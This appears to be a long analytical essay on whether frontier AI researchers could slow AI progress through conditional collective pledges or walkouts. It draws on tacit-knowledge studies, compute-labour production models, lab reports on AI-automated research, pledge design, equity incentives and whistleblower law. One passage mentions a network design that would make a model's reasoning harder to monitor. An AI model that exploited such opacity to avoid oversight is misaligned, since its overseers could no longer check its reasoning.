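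None of these labs stopped releasing models after losing important people, which is evidence that a lab doesn't collapse when a handful of its best researchers leave. But most of the departures happened over months or years, so the labs had time to promote and recruit. The people who left also usually kept building AI elsewhere. A pledge under which a hundred researchers stopped work on the same day, at every lab, would be much harder for the labs to withstand.

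### Know-how that nobody has written down

How well successors do depends partly on tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that bomb design relies on it so heavily that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if designers stopped work and trained no successors. A later generation would then have to reinvent much of what they knew.

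Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the two sociologists' distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so it can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means". Tacit knowledge passes mainly from person to person, though newcomers can also acquire it through long trial and error. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, they compare tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain.

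Their main historical evidence is how long it took other countries to copy the first American bombs. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design that the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority. The Soviet team still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

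The delay was partly due to the Soviet Union having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, not just to missing skills. But Mackenzie and Spinardi found that bomb-making required much more practical engineering than its inventors had expected. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because he thought the task would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

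Computers had not replaced experienced designers by the 1990s. American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but insisted in interviews that they still needed human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling as people retired.

Frontier AI has a similar mix of written and unwritten knowledge. When a researcher leaves, a lab can keep its code, training data and records of old experiments. But those files may not record why the team abandoned an approach, or which small irregularity early in a training run means it will fail weeks later. If everyone who knows these things leaves, the remaining staff may have to repeat expensive mistakes.

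The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, though. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered a world in which all designers stopped without successors, while AI labs train new people all the time. AI researchers can also run small experiments every day, so they can relearn a lost skill faster than weapons designers, who can rarely test a bomb. Even MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that somebody willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. By analogy, a lab that lost its experts could probably still train a model, but perhaps not one that advanced the frontier.

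### Why fast followers don't prove that leaders are replaceable

AI developers catch up with one another much faster than the bomb-makers did. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. The gap should be wider if the main obstacle were tacit knowledge that only the leading labs had. Much of what those labs know must therefore spread quickly or be fairly easy to rediscover.

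The lag measures only how long followers take to catch up, which is easier than deciding where to go next, so it doesn't show that other people could have done the leaders' work. A follower already knows that an approach succeeds, so it can skip many of the failures the leader went through. It can also read the leader's papers, hire the leader's former staff, or use the leader's model to generate training data.

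Follower labs may also have scarce experts. The 31 people who worked on all of DeepSeek's main papers could be as hard to replace as a similar group at OpenAI. The gap between two labs may be small because each has a good core team, rather than because neither needs one.

If all the leading labs stopped work, progress at the frontier would depend on how fast the followers could advance without anyone to copy. If they were four months behind and continued at full speed after catching up, the frontier would advance one-third less that year than it otherwise would have. If they continued at only half speed, it would advance two-thirds less. If they could only copy, it wouldn't advance at all.

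The four-month lag is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to tell which is right. Only the second and third cases would produce Coelho's twofold slowdown without anyone leaving the followers.

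## Whether compute and AI systems can stand in for researchers

When researchers leave a lab, the lab keeps its chips and AI systems. How much the departures slow progress depends partly on whether the remaining staff can make up for lost colleagues by using more computing power, and partly on how much of the research AI systems can do themselves. Economists have begun to model both questions, mainly to find out whether AI progress could become much faster, but the same models can also be used to estimate the effect of having fewer researchers.

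### Research as production from two inputs

The two main inputs to AI research are research compute and the labour of researchers and engineers. Research compute here means the computing power a lab uses for experiments and other research, not for training its final models or serving customers. The inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. For instance, a lab short of researchers might have software test a thousand settings when a good researcher would have known which ten to try. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, since researchers need chips to test their ideas and the chips are useful only when someone designs experiments to run on them.

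In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu combine the inputs with a standard formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute and L is labour. γ (gamma) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute counts relative to labour. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ). When σ is 0, the lab needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, so adding more of one doesn't help without more of the other.

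Research effort then determines how fast algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of today's algorithms, and φ (phi) determines whether past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find. λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many people work at once. θ (theta) only sets the scale.

### What the labs' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to pay over that period, and labs used so much more of it that staff made up a shrinking share of their costs. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

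Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest training run. The relevant price then depends on the size of that run as well as the price of compute. If the largest run grows tenfold while compute becomes half as expensive, an experiment at one-hundredth of that size costs five times as much. They found that such experiments had become more expensive relative to pay, yet staff made up a shrinking share of costs. A lab that could easily use researchers in place of experiments would have shifted its spending towards researchers, so this pattern suggests that the two are complements. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

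The two specifications give opposite answers because the first treats an hour on a chip as equally useful whatever the size of the frontier model, while the second assumes that useful experiments must grow with the model. The data are too weak to show which is right. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and they say their second estimate could be badly wrong if the number did change.

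*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, not one-third as much. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

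The first estimate isn't stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of pricing compute, which would make the inputs weak complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest labs could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Also asking how much progress they would make with half the researchers would come close to Coelho's question.

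### What the elasticity means for departures

Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of effective labour, which weights each researcher by their contribution. This is the formula with σ at 1, γ at one-half and compute unchanged. Halving the pace would then mean removing three-quarters of the effective labour, since the square root of a quarter is a half.

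Under the 80/20 pattern, the top 1,256 of Coelho's 10,000 researchers do three-quarters of the work, so about that many top researchers would have to leave to halve the pace of progress, instead of about 67. In a pool of 4,000, about 500 would have to leave instead of 27. If only the top 67 of the 10,000 left, progress would slow by 29%.

This result is less sensitive to how much the best people contribute. If contributions are almost inversely proportional to rank, the number needed is about 1,300. But it is more sensitive to replacement. If successors did even a quarter of the work of those who left, the pace would halve only if all 10,000 left.

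The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, keeping γ at one-half and λ at 1. Labour and compute are scaled so that the lab starts with one unit of each.

| σ | Labour to remove to halve the pace | Best people who do that much, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 50% | about 67 |
| 0.5 | 67% | about 540 |
| 0.7 | 71% | about 820 |
| 1 (square root) | 75% | about 1,256 |
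| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 85% | about 3,200 |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 100% | all 10,000 |

In this model, losing researchers does more damage when compute and researchers are complements, so a compute bottleneck doesn't imply that researchers matter less. Extra chips can't replace the researchers who leave.

That holds only if the lab has roughly the right number of researchers for its chips. Suppose it needs the two in fixed proportions but has twice the labour it needs for its chips. Half of the labour could then leave without slowing the lab, and three-quarters would again have to leave to halve its pace. Labs compete hard for both chips and star researchers, which suggests that neither is in such large surplus.

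### Experiments or judgement

Most of the argument about compute bottlenecks concerns what would happen if AI systems supplied a huge amount of extra research labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, sets out the sceptics' case. They argue that researchers need experiments to tell which ideas work, that experiments need chips, and that finding each new idea takes more experiments as the easy ideas run out. In the two-input model, if σ were about 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, even unlimited labour would make progress at most about six times as fast. If σ were 0.83, the limit would be about thirty times.

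Forethought expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. Factory estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Better researchers could also run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early or design more informative ones. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought argues that it didn't.

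Participants in LessWrong discussions say that compute for AI experiments grew by perhaps eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labs should have ended up with little use for more compute, yet they kept buying it. The reply is that labs needed more compute because their experiments had to grow. The disagreement therefore depends again on which of Whitfill and Wu's two specifications is right.

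Other LessWrong commenters think senior researchers' judgement is the scarce input. One divided research work into routine engineering, harder systems design, new ideas, and decisions about which directions deserve a large share of the lab's chips. Faster engineers can get results to the decision-makers sooner, but can't make those decisions for them. The commenter guessed that making engineering ten times faster might double the whole research staff's output.

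The opposing commenter replied that most of the labour is engineering, that many people have good enough judgement, and that AI companies seem to want fast engineers about as much as they want scientists. But the gain from faster coding depends on how long people wait for chips. If they spend half their time waiting for experiments and half writing code, coding ten times as fast raises their output by only about 80%. They could gain more by reorganising their work to wait less.

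For a walkout, the important question is how many people can choose good experiments. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. This suggests ability matters a great deal even when the chips stay the same, but eight guesses are weak evidence, and the best employees may be faster engineers as well as better at choosing experiments.

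Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives less weight to brilliant ideas, arguing that ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. But it also says that people still have better research taste than AI, meaning a better sense of which problems matter and which results to trust. Both claims can be true if routine work produces most of the gains and a few people decide where to direct it.

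### How much of the research AI systems do

The labs have published several figures on the work their AI systems do. They measured these themselves, and each covers something different.

Anthropic says it can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines added to its production code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 people on its research teams in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

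In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude "led", so the figure is closer to the share of projects Claude manages under supervision than to the share that would continue if the staff left.

OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

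Cunningham and colleagues also quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, which could have been almost nothing. But the figure shows that AI labour uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

None of this has yet produced an equally large jump in the pace of progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks released with it in September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. Individual researchers could still have made large gains, because in the square-root model effective labour must increase fourfold to double the pace, and Anthropic thinks the increase was smaller than that.

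Cunningham and colleagues also find the effect too weak, so far, to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their model, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if researchers' output really quadrupled over those 16 points, it grew by only about 9% per point, whereas growth of 15% per point would have increased it more than ninefold.

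The 15% threshold is a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. Progress below the threshold would gradually slow if labs stopped adding people and chips.

AI systems are much better at some parts of research than others. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and the test are fixed in advance, so this measures execution, not the choice of what to work on.

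To test research judgement, Anthropic used 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be able to correct some ordinary mistakes before it can replace the researchers with the best judgement.

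### Will staff influence fade or narrow?

If AI systems take over research, staff may no longer be able to slow it by leaving. Anthropic describes one possible future in which AI systems build their own successors, the supply of compute sets the pace, and people mainly oversee and check the work. Scher's automation forecast suggests the same. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a pledge that takes years to organise could come too late.

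Staff could lose much of their influence well before full automation. Whitfill and Wu's model counts AI systems that can fully replace researchers as extra labour. Under the square-root assumption, if those systems supplied a quarter of a lab's effective labour, the lab would keep half its pace even after every researcher left. The 26% of research that Claude led in August is slightly above that level, but humans still supervised that work.

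Influence could instead become concentrated among the few people who direct the AI systems. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, each person will steer far more work than before, and that companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Some LessWrong commenters expect labs to give an even larger share of their compute to their best researchers, because AI agents would help those people get more out of it. Both arguments imply that a lab would lose more when one of these people left, though neither is about strikes or resignations.

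*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for how much research a lab could do with unlimited compute when AI systems can perform only some of the tasks:

greatest research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and σ, which must be below 1, measures how easily one research task can replace another. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 4 times L with half of the tasks automated, 100 times L with 90% automated, and 10,000 times L with 99% automated. In every case, halving human labour halves the limit. With plentiful compute, the people doing the remaining tasks would therefore still limit the pace of research until AI systems could do every task.

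Those people might not be today's most famous researchers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of compute to test. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if that part no longer needed any compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Further progress would then depend on whoever could improve the other part.

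Their influence would also depend on who could replace them. Researchers whose tasks AI had taken over would be available to fill vacancies, and might learn the remaining work quickly if it needed only ordinary skill. If the work needed rare judgement, a very small group could slow a lab considerably.

Executives who decide how to divide the chips would also gain influence, but perhaps less than expected. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between the automation of machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model has no separate term for researchers, so resignations can't slow progress in it. At a given level of AI capability, the pace of progress grows with the square root of the compute used for capability research, which here includes training. If a lab cut the share of its compute devoted to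 this research from 50% to 25%, the period would lengthen only from 18 months to about 22, because the lab's total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes these values for illustration rather than estimating them from data, but the example shows how growth in compute could soon make up for even a large cut.

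## How a safety commitment by individuals could work

Researchers who worry about their lab's next model have some power over it for as long as the lab needs their work. They can use it by promising in advance what they will do. Promising to stop work is much riskier than signing a public statement, because they could lose their jobs. Few people want to take that risk alone, so one proposal asks them to commit only if enough colleagues do the same.

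### From signing a letter to resigning

| Commitment | Who can check it | What breaking it costs | What keeping it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a public statement | Anyone can see the name, but there is often no promised act to check | Some embarrassment | Little, especially if leaders sign too |
| Reporting dangers | Whoever should receive the report | Usually nothing, because few others know what the employee saw | Possibly the job |
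| Refusing certain tasks | Managers and close colleagues | The respect of colleagues who also refused | Promotion, possibly the job |
| Resigning if the company crosses a stated line | Anyone, if the line is clear and the crossing is public | Public reputation | Salary, unearned shares and influence inside the lab |

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. An Anthropic researcher risked little by signing something the chief executive had already signed. The signers did not promise to stop any work, so the list is better evidence of concern than of willingness to act.

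Reporting a danger can be much riskier for an employee. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers alleged that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers also warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which could happen whichever account is right.

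*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that companies are good at finding whistleblowers. Some check how often each employee opened a leaked document, on the theory that leakers reread it while deciding what to do. An employee who complains internally is an obvious suspect if the same complaint later becomes public. A promise to raise problems internally first therefore makes going public later riskier.

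A promise to refuse certain tasks has to specify which ones, because much work serves both safety and capabilities. An engineer who promises not to work on capabilities must still decide whether making models cheaper to run counts. A promise not to work on a training run until outside evaluators have tested the previous model is less ambiguous.

A promise to resign needs an equally clear line that the company must not cross. An employer that knows the exact wording may stop just short of that line, so signers might want a neutral panel to decide whether the company has crossed it. Someone who has resigned can no longer use the threat of leaving to bargain over what the lab does next, so a researcher may achieve more by first telling the employer what would make them stay.

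### The conditional pledge, step by step

In May 2026 *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on LessWrong, described a pledge to stop capability work for K months once at least N people at every frontier lab have signed. It leaves both numbers open and would work as follows:

1. A survey asks lab employees which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign.
2. Employees sign with their real names on a secure website, which checks that they work at one of seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek.
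3. The website keeps the names secret and publishes only the number of signers at each lab, without naming the lab.
4. Signers can withdraw if their circumstances change, and should do so if they leave the lab.
5. When every lab has N signers, the website publishes the names. The signers then take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

Because N applies to each lab separately, too few signers at one lab would keep the commitment from taking effect. If N were 100, and 500 people signed at each of six labs but only 99 at the seventh, everyone would keep working. A fixed number also requires a larger share of the staff at small labs. A hundred signers would equal about a fifth of the people credited for GPT-5 but half of those credited for DeepSeek-V3. Requiring a percentage of each lab's capability staff would be fairer, but the labs don't publish how many capability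 staff they have.

Keeping signers' names secret stops an employer from firing the first ten before anyone else joins. The published counts show signers how close they are to the threshold. The counts could also influence governments even if the pledge never takes effect, because the signers have offered to give something up. But a lab's managers can read the counts too, and might respond by offering bonuses or training replacements.

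The hardest practical problem is checking that signers work where they say they do. The proposal has no risk-free method, by its own account. The website could send a code to each person's work email address, but the employer controls the mail system and might notice. A lawyer could inspect payslips, or existing signers could vouch for colleagues they know, but both methods reveal names to someone who could leak them. If the checks were too loose, a hostile lab could sign up loyal employees who did not intend to stop work. That could trigger the pledge before it had enough real support.

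After the trigger, signers who broke their promise would risk only their reputations. Colleagues could see who was still training models, but the proposal includes no contract or fine. Signers could strengthen the promise by depositing money or shares with a third party, who would donate the deposit to charity if the signer kept working. This would probably reduce the number of signatures but make each one more reliable.

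The economist Alex Tabarrok has suggested paying the signers of a conditional contract if too few others join, so that signing is worthwhile even if the effort fails. A few hundred dollars would mean little to researchers with millions in shares, but a large payment might attract people who sign for the money and expect never to have to act. Some signers may withdraw as the count nears the threshold, so organisers could ask everyone to confirm shortly before the names are published.

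Even a complete halt would delay progress by less than its own length if the labs kept receiving new chips during it. In Gan's illustrative model, growth in compute alone doubles the pace of progress every year. A year after a three-month halt began, the labs would then be less than two months behind where they would otherwise have been. The larger hope behind the proposal is that governments would use the time and publicity to regulate AI.

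### Why a walkout can stop at one person

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that two nearly identical groups can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. He gives the example of a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person will start unprompted, another will join after seeing one rioter, the next needs to see two, and so on up to someone who needs to see 99. The first person prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and eventually all 100 riot.

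If the second person's threshold changes from one to two, the first person still acts, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. An observer might conclude that the first crowd was angry and the second peaceful, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

When only one person resigns, that is weak evidence that their colleagues don't share their concerns. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, senior staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Some of them might leave if enough colleagues did, while others may believe they can do more good by staying.

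A conditional pledge helps because it lets people act together instead of one after another. In the altered crowd, a pledge that took effect at three signers would be enough. The first person could sign, along with the two people who would each act only if two others did. Once those three acted, the fourth would join, then the fifth, and so on until all 100 had again acted.

Other groups need a higher number. Suppose five people would act alone or nearly alone, and each of the remaining 95 needs 40 others. A pledge set at 20 would attract only the five, because the rest would fear ending up in too small a group, but a pledge set at 41 could attract everyone. A pledge can therefore fail because N is too low as well as because it is too high, which is a good reason to begin with a survey.

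Some employees won't join however many others sign, because they disagree about the danger. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relays an Axios investigation, based on more than two dozen interviews, in which some researchers wanted to halt all new training and others believed that people would always be able to control the models. People may also care who has signed, not just how many. A junior engineer might feel safer with one famous colleague on the list than with ten unknown ones, but the website's secrecy would hide that colleague's name until the commitment was triggered.

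### Chosen signers and random ones

A pledge to stop work could need many more signers than the bus number, because an organiser can't choose who is willing to sign. If there are 10,000 researchers, their output follows the 80/20 pattern and the pace of progress is proportional to output, then the 67 most productive people produce half of all progress. Signers drawn at random would produce, on average, only their share of the headcount, so 5,000 of them would have to stop work to have the same effect.

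The table assumes that nobody replaces the signers, and treats each of the top 67 as equally productive.

| Who stops work | How many are in the top 67 | Average output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 67 people drawn at random | 0 or 1 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 people, none from the top 67 | 0 | 5% |
| 1,000 people drawn at random | About 7 | 10% |
| 1,000 people, including 40 of the top 67 | 40 | 35% |
| The top 67 | 67 | 50% |
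| 5,000 people drawn at random | About 34 | 50% |

A pledge's effect depends much more on who signs it than on how many people sign. Adding 40 key people to a pledge of about a thousand ordinary researchers increases its effect sevenfold. If progress instead grows with the square root of effective labour, halving the pace would take 7,500 randomly chosen signers or about 1,256 deliberately chosen ones.

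The most important researchers may be less likely than average to sign. They tend to have the best pay and the most say over what their lab does, and each one who stays becomes more valuable as others leave. But chief scientists signed "Pacing the Frontier", so senior people are sometimes willing to take a public position, at least when it risks little for them.

An organiser could count signers by role, for example by requiring half of each lab's pretraining leads to sign, as well as N people overall. But if a team has only four leads, publishing the count could reveal who signed. If the core is as small as Luan thinks, it might be better to approach its members privately than to put up a website.

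### What rivals, replacements and executives could do

The usual objection to slowing down is that somebody else will carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs to players who each do best by racing while the other stops. If that is accurate, a conditional promise isn't enough, because each side would gain by breaking it once the other had stopped. But if both would rather stop together than win the race, they mainly need assurance that the other will stop too, which a conditional pledge can provide. Altman and Amodei have both said that they want to pace AI development, which suggests they would rather stop together, though such statements are easy to make.

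Labs outside the pledge could still catch up during a halt. In May 2026 a reader of the pledge proposal estimated that Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leading model, and concluded that a year-long halt would need xAI's staff to take part. A shorter halt would give outsiders less time. If the nearest one were four months behind and kept its usual speed, a three-month halt would reduce the signers' lead to about one month.

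Employees who disagree with the pledge could also leave for a lab that is still racing. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that this risk gives a lab a reason never to pause, and recommends planning how to keep capability researchers happy during a pause. If the pledge covers every leading lab, those researchers have fewer places to go.

A lab can also promote or hire people to do the signers' work, though a mass pledge would remove many of the colleagues who could take over most easily. The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that a company would rather negotiate than lose a dozen top researchers. That is plausible if the dozen are in fact top researchers, but much less so if they are random employees of a lab with thousands.

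Repeated resignations could make a lab less cautious. Suppose 30 of its 100 researchers worry about safety, 20 of those 30 quit, and the lab replaces them with people who aren't worried. Only ten of the 100 would then be worried, so far fewer people might sign the next pledge. Two days after Coxon's announcement, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Joe Benton and Josh Engels were also moving to independent safety research.

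High pay may strengthen this selection by attracting people who care more about money than about safety. Fortune (2026) quoted Aline Lerner, whose company coaches people for job interviews, as saying that candidates will spend thousands of dollars to prepare because their salary can be $200,000 higher as a result.

A temporary stoppage avoids some of this loss because signers intend to return. Resignations can also draw public attention to AI risk. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, found that this attention surged in the days after Coxon's post, helped by chief executives who called for a slowdown. Later resignations would probably attract less attention, so people may not be able to influence the public this way often.

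A pledge at one lab alone would mostly help its competitors, especially if the most cautious researchers all work there. The essay on unions suggests agreements between groups at different labs. Its example is a "looped transformer", a network design that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. If Altman told his researchers that OpenAI had to build one before Anthropic did, the researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic built one. The essay includes the caveat that Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead.

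Executives can reassign people, ignore their demands or fire them, but they may also welcome the pressure. Competing companies that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which bans many agreements between competitors. Unions have more freedom to make agreements with each other, so the essay argues that researchers could arrange a slowdown that their chief executives want but can't negotiate themselves. However, American courts exempt unions from antitrust law only if they act in their own interest and don't combine with businesses, so a strike that two chief executives had quietly arranged might not qualify.

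### What the money does

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees (96%) held shares worth more than $1 million, and that about 600 had more than $100 million. CNN reported these estimates, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

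Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* noted that Reuters could not verify Hill's estimates. Another firm, Sacra, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million. Sacra counted only vested shares, which employees keep if they leave, and assumed a lower value for the company, so the two estimates may conflict less than they seem to. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put the number of early hires with at least $100 million at 400 or more.

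Unvested shares are the clearest reason to stay, because people normally lose them when they resign. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that employees' stock options had gained $119 billion by the end of September, of which $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion averages almost $9 million per employee, though individual amounts vary widely. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that employees understood what they could be giving up, and that few had left Anthropic as a result.

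Vested shares can also discourage action, since a walkout might reduce their price. Employees held an average of about $44 million in shares at the offer price. A 10% fall would reduce the average holding by $4.4 million on paper, and employees who had neither signed the pledge nor stopped work would lose money too.

But wealth also makes it easier to leave. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company's 2026 results. Someone with $10 million in vested shares could raise about $1 million immediately and $3.5 million more within months, before tax. According to Tech Brew, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each, and around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million.

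The balance is different for each person. An employee who joined in 2022 may have sold enough shares to live on and have few left to vest, while a star recruited in 2026 may lose nearly everything by leaving. Benson says employees' wealth has depended more on how early they joined than on their seniority. So the people who can most easily afford to stop work are not always those whose absence would slow the lab most.

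People who intend to give their money away have this conflict too. Zvi's *AI #195* says that Coxon pledged to donate his equity. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Anthropic will match pledged shares three to one for employees it hired before 17 May 2024, up to half of their vested holdings. A researcher who cares only about how much good those donations do still has a reason to want the share price to rise. Labs that wanted staff to accept a pause could pay a larger share of salaries in cash, which keeps its value when the lab stops capability work.

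### What the law protects

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company, or risk losing their vested equity. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI then abandoned the practice and released most former employees from the agreements they had signed. Without that change, a researcher who kept a promise to resign could have been unable to explain why.

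California bars employers from using separation agreements to stop workers from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, but this doesn't help someone who wants to criticise a lawful training run as reckless. Federal securities rules also bar companies from using confidentiality terms to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

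The 2026 law's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so most pretraining researchers probably don't qualify. They can use an older California law, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, or who refuses to take part in one. Because the 2026 law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, a capability researcher who reported that the company had ignored its framework would have a good case. Neither law gives general protection for going to a journalist.

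Federal whistleblower protection depends mostly on the kind of wrongdoing reported. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects its employees if they report suspected shareholder fraud, which could include lies to investors about safety. A danger that the company had honestly disclosed would not count as fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect people who report AI dangers even when the company has broken no law.

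The National Labor Relations Act can protect employees who refuse to work. It covers two or more private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. But in 2004 the National Labor Relations Board denied protection to two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had acted for the residents rather than the staff.

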